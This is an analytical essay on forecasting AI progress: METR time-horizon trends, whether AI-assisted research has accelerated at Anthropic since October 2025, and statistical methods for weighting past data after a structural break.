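A statistical reanalysis posted on a discussion forum in February 2026 found that four growth paths fit METR's time-horizon data about equally well: a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. Their forecasts differ widely. The curve that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the other three eventually do. A METR researcher replied that the data from before 2023, which the reanalysis had left out, would probably rule out some of the paths. But with those data added, the four still scored nearly the same.

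This seems to contradict Epoch AI's finding that a single line does worse on METR's data, but the two tests measure different things. The reanalysis hid one observation at a time and predicted it from the others. Its model also lets each AI's ability depart from the growth path, so the prediction depends largely on the AI's results on other tasks, whichever path is assumed, and the test has little power to tell the paths apart. Epoch AI's backtest predicts results for AIs that are not in the data at all, which is closer to what a forecaster needs. Both analyses still support the conclusion that the data cannot identify one long-term path, though the reanalysis did not test a path with a bend.

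Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make the most direct case for a slowdown in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 19, 2025, and found that growth was fastest on June 6, 2025 and slowed after that. Their measure of fit, the mean squared error in minutes, was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

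That comparison favours the S-curve by design. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model. The comparison instead adds up squared errors in minutes, which gives nearly all the weight to the latest models. Predicting ten minutes for a model with a five-minute horizon adds 25 to the total, while a 20% miss on a 160-minute horizon adds over 1,000. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason, and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

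Later results contradict the S-curve. An S-curve grows fastest when it is halfway to its ceiling. This one grows fastest around June 2025, when METR's values were about 100 minutes, so its ceiling would be a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same task suite. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. METR had changed its suite by then, but that change raised GPT-5's horizon by only 55%, so it explains a small part of the difference.

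Ge and colleagues also propose a more interesting model, in which capability is a product:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own S-curve. Base ability grows fastest in November 2024 and reasoning ability in June 2026. A product of S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints provably grows roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. A long exponential trend could therefore come from a series of separate technologies that each level off, in which case it continues only as long as new ones arrive.

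This model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then levels off. Doubling every seven months from the last model in the data gives a horizon of about six hours on that date. Opus 4.6 had twice that in February, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so both the predicted plateau and the exponential at the old rate were too low. Neither failure refutes the general argument about successive technologies, which concerns the arrival of the next one. Ge and colleagues present their curves as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

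### Shifts that come from the measure

METR's change of task suite in January 2026 shows that changing the measure can shift the measured trend even when the AI models stay the same. The new suite lowered the time horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones. According to METR, the horizon's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised yearly growth from about tenfold to about 17-fold.

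| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-4's time horizon grew by two thirds of a doubling during 2023 on the old suite, but hardly grew on the new one. This difference alone makes progress in the following years look more like a sudden acceleration. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The new evaluation software contributed less to the difference. On the old tasks, it lowered the estimate for GPT-4o from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and raised the one for Claude Sonnet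 4.5 from 122 minutes to 164, but METR could not distinguish most such changes from chance.

Within either suite, the doubling time since 2023 is about 1.5 times the doubling time since 2024. Comparing the old suite's doubling time since 2023 (165 days) with the new suite's since 2024 (89 days) would make growth seem to have become almost twice as fast, because the new tasks make growth look faster in both periods. The 2024 speed-up is similar in both suites, which is some evidence that it is more than a product of task selection, although the suites share most of their tasks.

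Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, which raises another doubt about the speed-up. On METR's old suite, the frontier horizon rose from 8.5 minutes in November 2023 to about 30 in October 2024, so it was within that range during the year to which most analyses date the speed-up. Small gains in ability could therefore have produced large gains in horizon.

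But Nguyen and Fithian's results also limit this worry. The study estimates each AI's ability from its successes and failures, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line method averages over the whole suite, so the flat stretch has little effect on it, and the published series behaves more like a measure of ability than of task length. A bend in that series therefore can't come from the flat stretch alone. The study's improved horizons predict held-out results better than the standard method on all 12 measures, with the largest improvements for AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes. The study does not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

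METR's data contain less information than the same number of independent attempts would. If an AI's repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and an analysis that treats every attempt as independent will overstate the evidence that a change in the trend is real.

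A broader objection, posted on a discussion forum in August 2026, is that the ECI and the time horizons may share a flaw, so their agreement about 2024 would not count as two pieces of evidence. The same gain in ability raises scores faster on tests that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. METR's suite combines very short tasks with longer, multi-step ones, which probably separate models more sharply, and the frontier moved from the short tasks to the longer ones at about the time of the speed-up. The ECI also gained many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning around then. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, by the post's estimate. WeirdML V2, which shows no speed-up, is a single benchmark and separates models less sharply.

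The ECI's statistical model allows for some of this, because it estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models. But the correction works only if the benchmarks' S-curves differ only in position and steepness. Neither METR's method nor Nguyen and Fithian's makes such an allowance for individual tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's assumes that all tasks separate models equally sharply, so its close match with METR's values doesn't rule out the objection. The objection's author considers the evidence inconclusive, and the WeirdML result has at least two other explanations: the benchmark's unusual restrictions and its short history. A benchmark that has stayed the same since before 2024, covers a wide range of difficulty and tests reasoning would settle the question, but most benchmarks soon become too easy for new models.

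If sharper tests caused the bend, the faster rise in the index would not mean faster progress. That matters a great deal for a forecast of what AI can do. It may matter little for a forecast of the index itself, because the index will keep rising at the new rate for as long as the tests stay equally sharp.

### How soon a test can detect a shift

Ho and colleagues needed two to three months to detect a simulated doubling of the pace, but that figure is optimistic. In their simulations, the true capability of AI models rises along a line that suddenly steepens, while new benchmarks get harder at a steady rate. The method estimates each model's capability from the resulting scores alone. It then fits two lines to the frontier, with the break at an unknown date, and flags an acceleration if the ratio of the slopes exceeds a threshold.

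Noise has the largest effect on how long an acceleration takes to detect. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, an eightfold acceleration took about as long to detect as a twofold one.

The method also raises many false alarms. In simulations where the trend did not change, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If one period in ten contained a real doubling of the pace and the test caught every one, 100 periods would produce 10 real alarms and about 34 false ones, so less than a quarter of the alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide what to investigate further, and suggest that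 methods designed for data that arrive one point at a time might do better.

On the real data, the test finds a break in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.352 units a year to 0.689. The ratio is 1.95, just under the threshold of two, so the alarm would have missed the one historical speed-up that several analyses agree on. A lower threshold would have caught it but would also have raised even more false alarms.

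The ECI records also illustrate the delay. Suppose an analyst compares a single straight line with a line that bends on April 8, 2024, counting the date as a parameter, and repeats the comparison after each new record. With data up to o1 in December 2024, the straight line still has the better BIC, by 1.8. The two models are almost level after o3 in April 2025. The bending line is ahead by 1.8 after o3-pro in June and by 2.7 after GPT-5 in August, 16 months after the estimated break. Two is a common minimum for taking a BIC difference seriously. An analyst at the time would also have had to find the date, and would have worked with earlier versions of the scores.

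In those 16 months, a frontier growing by 15.5 points a year instead of 8.3 gains an extra 9.6 points. A forecaster who waits for a test to confirm a shift before changing the growth rate will make large errors in the meantime, but one who reacts to every alarm will often change the rate when the trend hasn't shifted. The speed-up reported at Anthropic since October 2025 is recent enough for this delay to matter.

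## The speed-up reported at Anthropic since October 2025

Anthropic's models appear to have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. But the newest models behind this finding are unreleased, and most of the evidence about the cause of the speed-up is confidential. Forecasters therefore have to judge whether the trend has shifted without much of the data.

### METR's access and Anthropic's redactions

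METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5, after working with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. METR wanted to know whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up was due to AI.

Anthropic shared with METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, code output and staff surveys, according to a list quoted in the newsletter thezvi. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic denied a small number of METR's data requests. METR accepts no payment for such work, but Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the AI companies it evaluates give it free access to their models.

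In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

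Under a separate October agreement, six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors and can publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. These terms did not apply to the November 5 assessment.

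### The estimate of 1.9

METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas gives a hypothetical example in which the index used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 30, so the pace has doubled. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, it would gain 28.5 points a year.

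Based on all the evidence it saw, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but "would not be surprised" if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project hold this view, though the team had some disagreements.

The range of 1.3 to 3 is better supported, because it appears in METR's text as thezvi quotes it, in the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, and in Infobae's article from the day after publication. Some early reports give 1.5 to 2.5, which is less plausible because it is narrower than the interval for the AECI estimate alone, even though the broader judgement has more sources of error. The 1.3 to 3 range is not a confidence interval, although thezvi labels it as one.

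#### The comparison period and the break date

The ratio depends on which earlier years the analyst uses. The period in METR's broader judgement starts in March 2024, just before the industry-wide speed-up that Epoch AI dates to April 2024. Suppose a company's scores grew at the industry's rates of 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards, then at 29.5 from October 2025. Its pace since October 2025 would be 1.9 times its pace between April 2024 and October 2025, but 2.4 times its pace over the whole period from March 2023 to October 2025. METR also warns that Anthropic's own growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the ratio too high.

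The estimated speed-up also depends on the break date. If growth rose from 15 points a year to 28.5 in October 2025, the true ratio is 1.9. An analyst who dated the change three months too late would count some fast months in the earlier period and get a ratio of about 1.7. Dating it three months too early would mix slow months into the later period and give nearly the same result. But an analyst who chooses the date because the line looks steepest after it will tend to get a ratio that is too high.

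METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and without certain models. Almost every version gave a ratio of about two, according to Rodriguez. Thomas adds that the choice of method moves the estimate by more than the confidence interval suggests. Both can be true if most versions agree and a few give very different ratios. The checks are good evidence that the scores rose faster, but they all use Anthropic's scores, so they cannot correct for a fault in the index.

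#### A threshold at two

The comparison period matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Using the fastest earlier rate instead of an average one makes the calculated speed-up smaller.

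Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR estimated 1.97 from the company's private data. The interval, 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic then wrote in a stock market filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and Rodriguez reports that in its latest filing, the company says it has crossed it.

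### How the unreleased models change the trend

The Indian Express names three recent unreleased models in METR's data. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. Including unreleased models raised the ratio only from 1.7 to 1.9, which is well inside the interval, but these models matter more for the shape of the trend.

thezvi notes that, judging by public models alone, the faster growth could still be a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. The philosopher Toby Ord defends a milder version of this reading. He points out that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. He finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before once that gain is accounted for.

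The table shows when these explanations can be told apart. It assumes an earlier rate of 15 points a year and, for the two explanations with a jump, a gain of 7.5 points at the start of April 2026. That jump equals half a year of progress at the earlier rate. With it, growth at Ord's 1.4 times the earlier rate gives the same total gain after one year as steady growth at 1.9 times that rate.

| Points gained since October 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 |
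|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate | 14.3 | 21.4 | 28.5 | 42.8 |
| One jump, then the earlier rate | 15.0 | 18.8 | 22.5 | 30.0 |
| One jump, with 1.4 times the earlier rate throughout | 18.0 | 23.3 | 28.5 | 39.0 |

Right after the jump, the scores barely distinguish steady growth from a jump with no change in the rate. By October the two predictions are six points apart, so the evidence against a single jump comes from Models 2 to 4. These models are much weaker evidence against Ord's version, which is constructed to reach the same total in October. The choice between his rate and METR's still affects the next forecast, because over the following year the frontier would gain 21 points at Ord's rate (1.4 times the earlier rate) and 28.5 at METR's (1.9 times).

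The size of the assumed jump is realistic. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post from Forecasting AI Futures, estimates that Mythos Preview is at least six months ahead of schedule. The post cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models, and suggests that progress may slow again as compute returns to its trend. It reports finding no reliable compute estimates to check this.

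Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores are only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic left unredacted, and that METR's conclusion doesn't rest mainly on them. This is a fair defence of METR's judgement, but outsiders have only the scores, so it doesn't help them choose between 1.4 and 1.9.

Unreleased models bring two further difficulties. Analysts have to date them the same way as public ones. If a company releases each model three months after training it, and an analyst uses release dates for the older models but the training date for the newest, a year's gain of 15 points seems to take nine months, and the rate appears to rise from 15 points a year to 20 even though it hasn't changed. Outsiders also cannot test unreleased models. Forecasting AI Futures raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more for its internal benchmarks, which would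 inflate its scores relative to Epoch AI's. This would look like a speed-up only if the inflation grew over time, because a constant amount would not change the growth rate.

### METR's case for AI assistance

The faster growth in scores is a measurement. METR's explanation for it is a separate claim with weaker public support.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic had been using more compute every year, and steady growth in compute goes with a steady trend. For compute to make the trend steeper, it would have to grow much faster than before. For example, if compute used to grow fourfold a year and accounted for half of all progress, with better algorithms accounting for the rest, its contribution would have to triple to double the total without algorithms improving faster. Compute would then have to grow 4³ = 64-fold a year. METR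 had Anthropic's compute figures and would probably have noticed growth like that. Its finding weakens Ord's reading but does not refute it, since a single training run can be unusually large for its date even when compute grows at the old pace over several years.

METR expects research to bring diminishing returns, so if training compute did not cause the speed-up, something else must have grown a great deal. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it calls this number very uncertain. On that estimate, if Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR believes other causes played a large role in late 2025 and AI's contribution has grown since. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it has lasted.

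Rodriguez also points out that the speed-up began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. This timing is weak evidence, because METR gives other causes a large role at that point. Early in 2026, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish, and by August it did about a quarter of it under supervision. If AI was already speeding up research in late 2025, it must have done so mostly as an assistant. METR's interviews support this, since staff described AI assistance, rather than fully autonomous contributions, as the main source of the gains.

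#### Staff estimates and code output

In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, citing its sample size, the framing of its questions and METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

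Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, calculates how productive staff would have to be if AI had doubled the pace. Total progress depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

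√(labour × experiment compute)

If the compute for experiments stays the same, making discoveries two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about 10 times because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

That is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but the match proves little. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and the poll result is no more certain. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the speed-up, so it can show only that this explanation is consistent. If the true ratio is 1.4, or if experiment compute has grown faster than before, much less extra labour is needed.

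Code output gives another rough estimate of the speed-up. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, though he stresses that this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree (Kwa, 2026). He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, so the true gain is smaller if AI writes longer code for the same function. A doubling is well below the four to nine times in Cotra's calculation, but Kwa's figure is a minimum and covers only coding.

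### Rising inputs and catching up

Naam reports a different explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This need not contradict METR's finding, because METR excluded only training compute, and a company can also spend more on experiments, staff and data.

Part of the disagreement may be about how to classify spending on AI agents. When Anthropic uses more computing power to run Claude as a research assistant, an economist can count that computing power as a rising input, while METR would count the resulting progress as the work of AI. Both descriptions would be correct, but they lead to different forecasts. A speed-up that depends on rapidly rising spending will fade if spending growth slows, whereas one that comes from better assistants can continue as long as the assistants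 keep improving. Imas and Garicano do not settle how much of the gain came from AI.

Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the frontier. Suppose two companies each gain 15 points a year, and one is 10 points behind. If it draws level within a year, it gains 25 points, 1.7 times its old rate, while the frontier moves no faster than before. Catching up cannot sustain that pace, because once the company is level it can no longer gain by copying the leader.

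Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR accepts that this may be because Anthropic was catching up. Another possible reason is that Anthropic tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. The industry's public frontier fits Naam's explanation better. It rose by 15.8 points a year between August 2025 and September 2026, almost exactly its pace since April 2024.

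Catching up with rivals is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's unreleased models, which are stronger than any public model. But rivals may also have unreleased models, and without their scores, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has moved ahead or only caught up.

#### What outsiders cannot check

Cotra notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for believing that AI is now the main cause. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them. A forecaster should therefore treat the 80% as a well-informed evaluator's opinion, worth more weight than an outsider's guess but less than a published measurement that others could repeat.

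Anthropic removed evidence that might help competitors, so what is missing is not a random sample. It probably consists of the most specific facts about what is driving progress. The redactions affect the explanation for the speed-up much more than the AECI estimate, which METR could publish, so more careful analysis of the public version can't settle the dispute over causes. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, but it would help settle the dispute only if it disclosed some of the redacted material.

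The AECI mostly covers tasks that are easy to grade, so the speed-up may be smaller on messier work, though it could also be larger. Rodriguez notes that AI's mathematics scores have not accelerated much, even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### What it implies for other companies

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and whether its result applies elsewhere depends on what caused the speed-up. If AI assistance doubled the pace, other companies with equally capable models should see a similar speed-up once their researchers use those models as heavily. If the main cause was one large training run, a rival could expect a jump when it does a comparable run, but no lasting change in its rate of progress. If Anthropic was mostly catching up, the result is not evidence about companies that were already at the frontier.

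OpenAI is the most useful comparison because it also has an internal index. It has gained 16.4 points a year on that index since August 2025, which is close to the industry's rate since 2024 and far from double it. However, the two scales may differ, and there is no earlier OpenAI rate to compare with. Multiplying OpenAI's growth by 1.9 because of Anthropic's result would be a mistake.

Forecasters can more safely apply the lesson about unreleased models. Any company may have systems well ahead of its public ones, so a steady public trend is weak evidence that its internal progress is steady. Anthropic's next releases could lift the industry's frontier quickly if they include the models METR saw. That possibility is a reason to forecast the public frontier with a central rate of about 15 points a year and more room above it than below.

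## How much of the past to use after a shift

A central rate of about 15 points a year is based almost entirely on data from after April 2024. Including some older data can make the forecast more accurate, even though they pull it toward a pace that no longer applies, because the average of a few new observations is unreliable. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) works out this trade-off for regression models. For an average growth rate, the derivation takes only a few lines of algebra.

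### Bias against variance

Suppose a forecaster measures growth over equal periods, such as quarters, with n1 observations before the shift and n2 after it, N in all. The true growth rate is μ before the shift and μ + δ afterwards. Each observation contains independent noise with variance σ². The forecaster wants to estimate μ + δ.

The average of the new observations has no bias, and its expected squared error is

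σ² / n2

The average of all N observations has a smaller variance, σ²/N, but the old observations pull it away from the new rate by δ · n1/N. Its expected squared error is the square of this bias plus the variance:

δ² · (n1/N)² + σ²/N

Pooling everything is therefore better when δ² · (n1/N)² is less than σ²/n2 − σ²/N, which equals σ² · n1/(n2 · N). Multiplying both sides by (N/n1)² gives

δ² < σ² · N / (n1 · n2)

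The right-hand side also equals σ²/n1 + σ²/n2, the variance of the difference between the two averages. So pooling is better whenever the true shift is smaller than the standard error of its estimate.

The forecaster can also keep the old data but count them less. If the new average gets weight w and the old average gets 1 − w, the expected squared error is

(1 − w)² · (δ² + σ²/n1) + w² · σ²/n2

and it is smallest at

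w = (δ² + σ²/n1) / (δ² + σ²/n1 + σ²/n2)

With no shift, w is n2/N, which is the same as pooling. As the shift or the amount of new data grows, w approaches one.

Epoch AI estimated that the ECI rose 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards. Suppose a forecaster in April 2025 has eight quarters of old data and four of new, and σ is 10 points a year, so that a typical quarter's gain is 2.5 points off the trend. The shift δ is 7.2, and its square, 51.8, is above the pooling threshold of 100 · 12/32 = 37.5, so the new data alone give a better forecast than the pooled average. The best weight on the new data is (51.8 + 12.5) / (51.8 + 12.5 + 25) = 0.72, and the forecast is 0.72 · 15.5 + 0.28 · 8.3, or about 13.5 points a year.

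| Data used | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four new quarters only | 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| New quarters and the last old one | 2.1 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| New quarters and the last four old ones | 13.0 | 12.5 | 25.5 |
| All 12 quarters, equally weighted | 23.0 | 8.3 | 31.4 |
| All 12 quarters, with w = 0.72 | 4.1 | 13.9 | 18.0 |

The best single window starts just one quarter before the shift. According to *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013), the whole history is the best single window only if δ² is below half the pooling threshold, which here means a shift of less than 4.3 points. For shifts between 4.3 and 6.1 points, pooling all the data beats using only the new data, but a window of intermediate length beats both.

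### What the formula leaves out

The value of 10 for σ is probably too high. The five gains between successive records in the earlier ECI trials, from o1 to GPT-6 Astra, correspond to growth rates of 9 to 18 points a year, with a standard deviation of about three. Growth rates measured from record to record are smoother than quarterly ones, so three may be too low for σ. If σ were three, the weight on the new data would be 0.96 and the forecast would be 15.2. If σ were 20, the forecast would drop to 11.9.

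Noise can also differ between the two periods. Pesaran and Timmermann show that old data are more useful if the noise increased at the shift and less useful if it decreased. In Epoch AI's records, the variance around the earlier line is about ten times the variance around the later one. If the same holds for growth rates, the old average has a variance of 125 instead of 12.5, the weight on the new data rises to 0.88, and the forecast rises to 14.6.

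A larger problem is that the forecaster doesn't know δ. If the estimate of 7.2 came only from these 12 quarters, its standard error would be 6.1, and the data would be compatible with anything from no shift to a shift of 19 points, with corresponding weights from 0.33 to 0.94. Random error also makes the square of an estimated shift too large, on average by the variance of the estimate. Subtracting that variance leaves 51.8 − 37.5 = 14.3, which lowers the weight to 0.52 and the forecast to 12.0.

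Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, designed a test of whether allowing for a shift would improve the forecast, rather than just whether a shift exists. In a large number of macroeconomic series, they found that shifts that matter for forecasting are much rarer than the usual tests indicate. The pooling rule helps explain why. If the date of the shift is known, an estimated shift of about two standard errors is enough to reject a shift of zero. But pooling only starts to make the forecast worse when the true shift exceeds one standard error, and being equally confident of that requires an estimate of about 2.65 standard errors.

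The formula also assumes independent observations, but successive frontier records are correlated because record-setting models share training methods. A good year for one method raises several observations together. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two quarters in the same period, the four new quarters contain as much information as 2.1 independent ones. The weight on them falls to 0.66 and the forecast to 13.0. Measurement error has the opposite effect. A score that is too high makes one quarter's growth look fast and the next quarter's look slow, and these errors cancel in the average.

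### Ways to weight the past

Pesaran and colleagues derive *step weights*, which are equal within each period and change only at the shift. For an average, these weights reproduce the 0.72 above, with each new quarter counting about five times as much as an old one. With two shifts, the oldest data can get the largest weight. One of the paper's examples has 100 observations, with shifts after the 30th and 60th. The middle period lies well above the current level and the first somewhat below it, so their biases partly cancel. As a result, each of the oldest 30 observations gets 20% more weight than each of the newest 40.

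Step weights require the date of the shift, and Pesaran and colleagues find that getting the date wrong usually does more harm than getting the size wrong. They therefore also propose *robust weights*, which average the step weights over every possible date. The weight of observation t out of T is roughly proportional to −ln(1 − t/T), so it rises smoothly toward the most recent data.

*Exponential discounting* makes the weights proportional to γ^j, where j is the age of an observation and γ is between zero and one. This is close to optimal if the growth rate drifts a little in every period instead of shifting once, and in that case the Kalman filter converges to the same weights. With a γ of 0.8 per quarter, the weight halves about every three quarters. For a σ of 10, this discount is right if the growth rate, measured in points a year, typically changes by 2.2 from one quarter to the next.

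*Window averaging* makes a forecast from each possible window and takes the mean of the forecasts. Every window includes the latest data, but only the long ones include the oldest, so older data again get less weight. The forecaster only needs to choose a minimum window length.

The table compares these methods on the same 12 quarters, assuming that growth was exactly 8.3 points a year in each quarter before the shift and 15.5 in each quarter after it.

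| Method | Weight on the four new quarters | Forecast, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 10.7 |
| Exponential discounting, γ = 0.8 | 0.63 | 12.9 |
| Average over windows of 2 to 12 quarters | 0.64 | 12.9 |
| Robust weights | 0.66 | 13.1 |
| Step weights, shift known | 0.72 | 13.5 |
| New quarters only | 1 | 15.5 |

The three methods that ignore the date of the shift give nearly the same forecast, which is close to the one from the step weights. This is partly luck, because the shift fell two thirds of the way through the data. If it had come in the last quarter, these methods would have put far too little weight on the new rate.

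### Intercept correction

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry analysed another remedy in the 1990s, one that forecasters had long used informally. *Intercept correction* keeps the old model but adds its latest error to every forecast:

corrected forecast for T + k = model's forecast for T + k + (y(T) − model's value for T)

If the level has jumped, adding the latest error to the forecast moves the whole line to the new level, even if we don't know when the jump happened. But the latest error also contains noise, which this correction carries into the forecast. In the simplest case, where the old line is known exactly and the noise has variance σ², the expected squared error for the next observation is s² + σ² without the correction and 2σ² with it, where s is the size of the jump. The correction therefore lowers the expected squared error when the jump is larger than the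 standard deviation of the noise. Averaging the last few errors reduces the noise but makes the correction slower to respond.

Intercept correction doesn't fix a change in slope. Suppose the ECI frontier had grown by 8.3 points a year and then sped up to 15.5. The old trend line would be 7.2 points too low after one year and 14.4 after two. A forecaster who raises the line to the current level after the first year starts from the right place, but the forecast for the end of the second year is still 7.2 points too low. Correcting the slope with the latest quarter's growth would mean estimating it from a window of one observation.

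The correction did well in September 2026, when the slope had not changed much. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1.7 points above the line through the reasoning models' records, so the correction raised the line's forecast for September 3 from 165.1 to 166.8, close to the 167 that GPT-6 Astra scored. Part of the 1.7 could easily have been noise, in which case the correction would have made the forecast worse.

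### Results from simulations and economic data

Pesaran and colleagues tested the weighting methods on 10,000 simulated series. In the version closest to the AI problem, each series has 50 observations, and its mean shifts after the 45th. The table gives each method's mean squared forecast error divided by that of a simple average of all the data, so a value above one means the method did worse than ignoring the shift. The ECI example, with a shift of 0.72σ, falls between the first two columns.

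| Method | Shift of 0.5σ | Shift of σ | Shift of 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step weights, true shift known | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Step weights, estimated shift | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Only data after the estimated shift | 1.06 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Robust weights | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Robust weights, shift known to be recent | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Window averaging | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Exponential discounting, estimated γ | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

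For the smallest shift, estimating its date and acting on the estimate did more harm than good. For the largest, the estimates were accurate enough for the step weights and the new-data-only forecast to cut the error by two thirds. Knowing only that the shift came in the last quarter of the data helped more than a statistical estimate of the exact date. That row of the table is the most useful for AI forecasters, who have similar knowledge because they know when the first reasoning models appeared.

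When the mean drifted gradually instead, exponential discounting cut the error by 30% if the drift was fast. If the drift was slow, it did about 4% worse than a simple average of all the data, because 50 observations were too few to estimate γ well.

Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations use a different model, in which a series depends on its own last value and on another variable. When a large change came after 75 of 100 observations, using only the data after the estimated break reduced the squared error to 0.40 of its full-sample value, compared with 0.56 for window averaging. When the change was half as large, window averaging did better, at 0.79 against 0.86. When there was no change, window averaging increased the squared error by 3%. A method that calculated the best trade-off from the estimated date and size of the break usually did slightly worse than using only the data after the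 estimated break, because the estimates were too inaccurate. For the large change after observation 75, the estimated date was, on average, observation 62.

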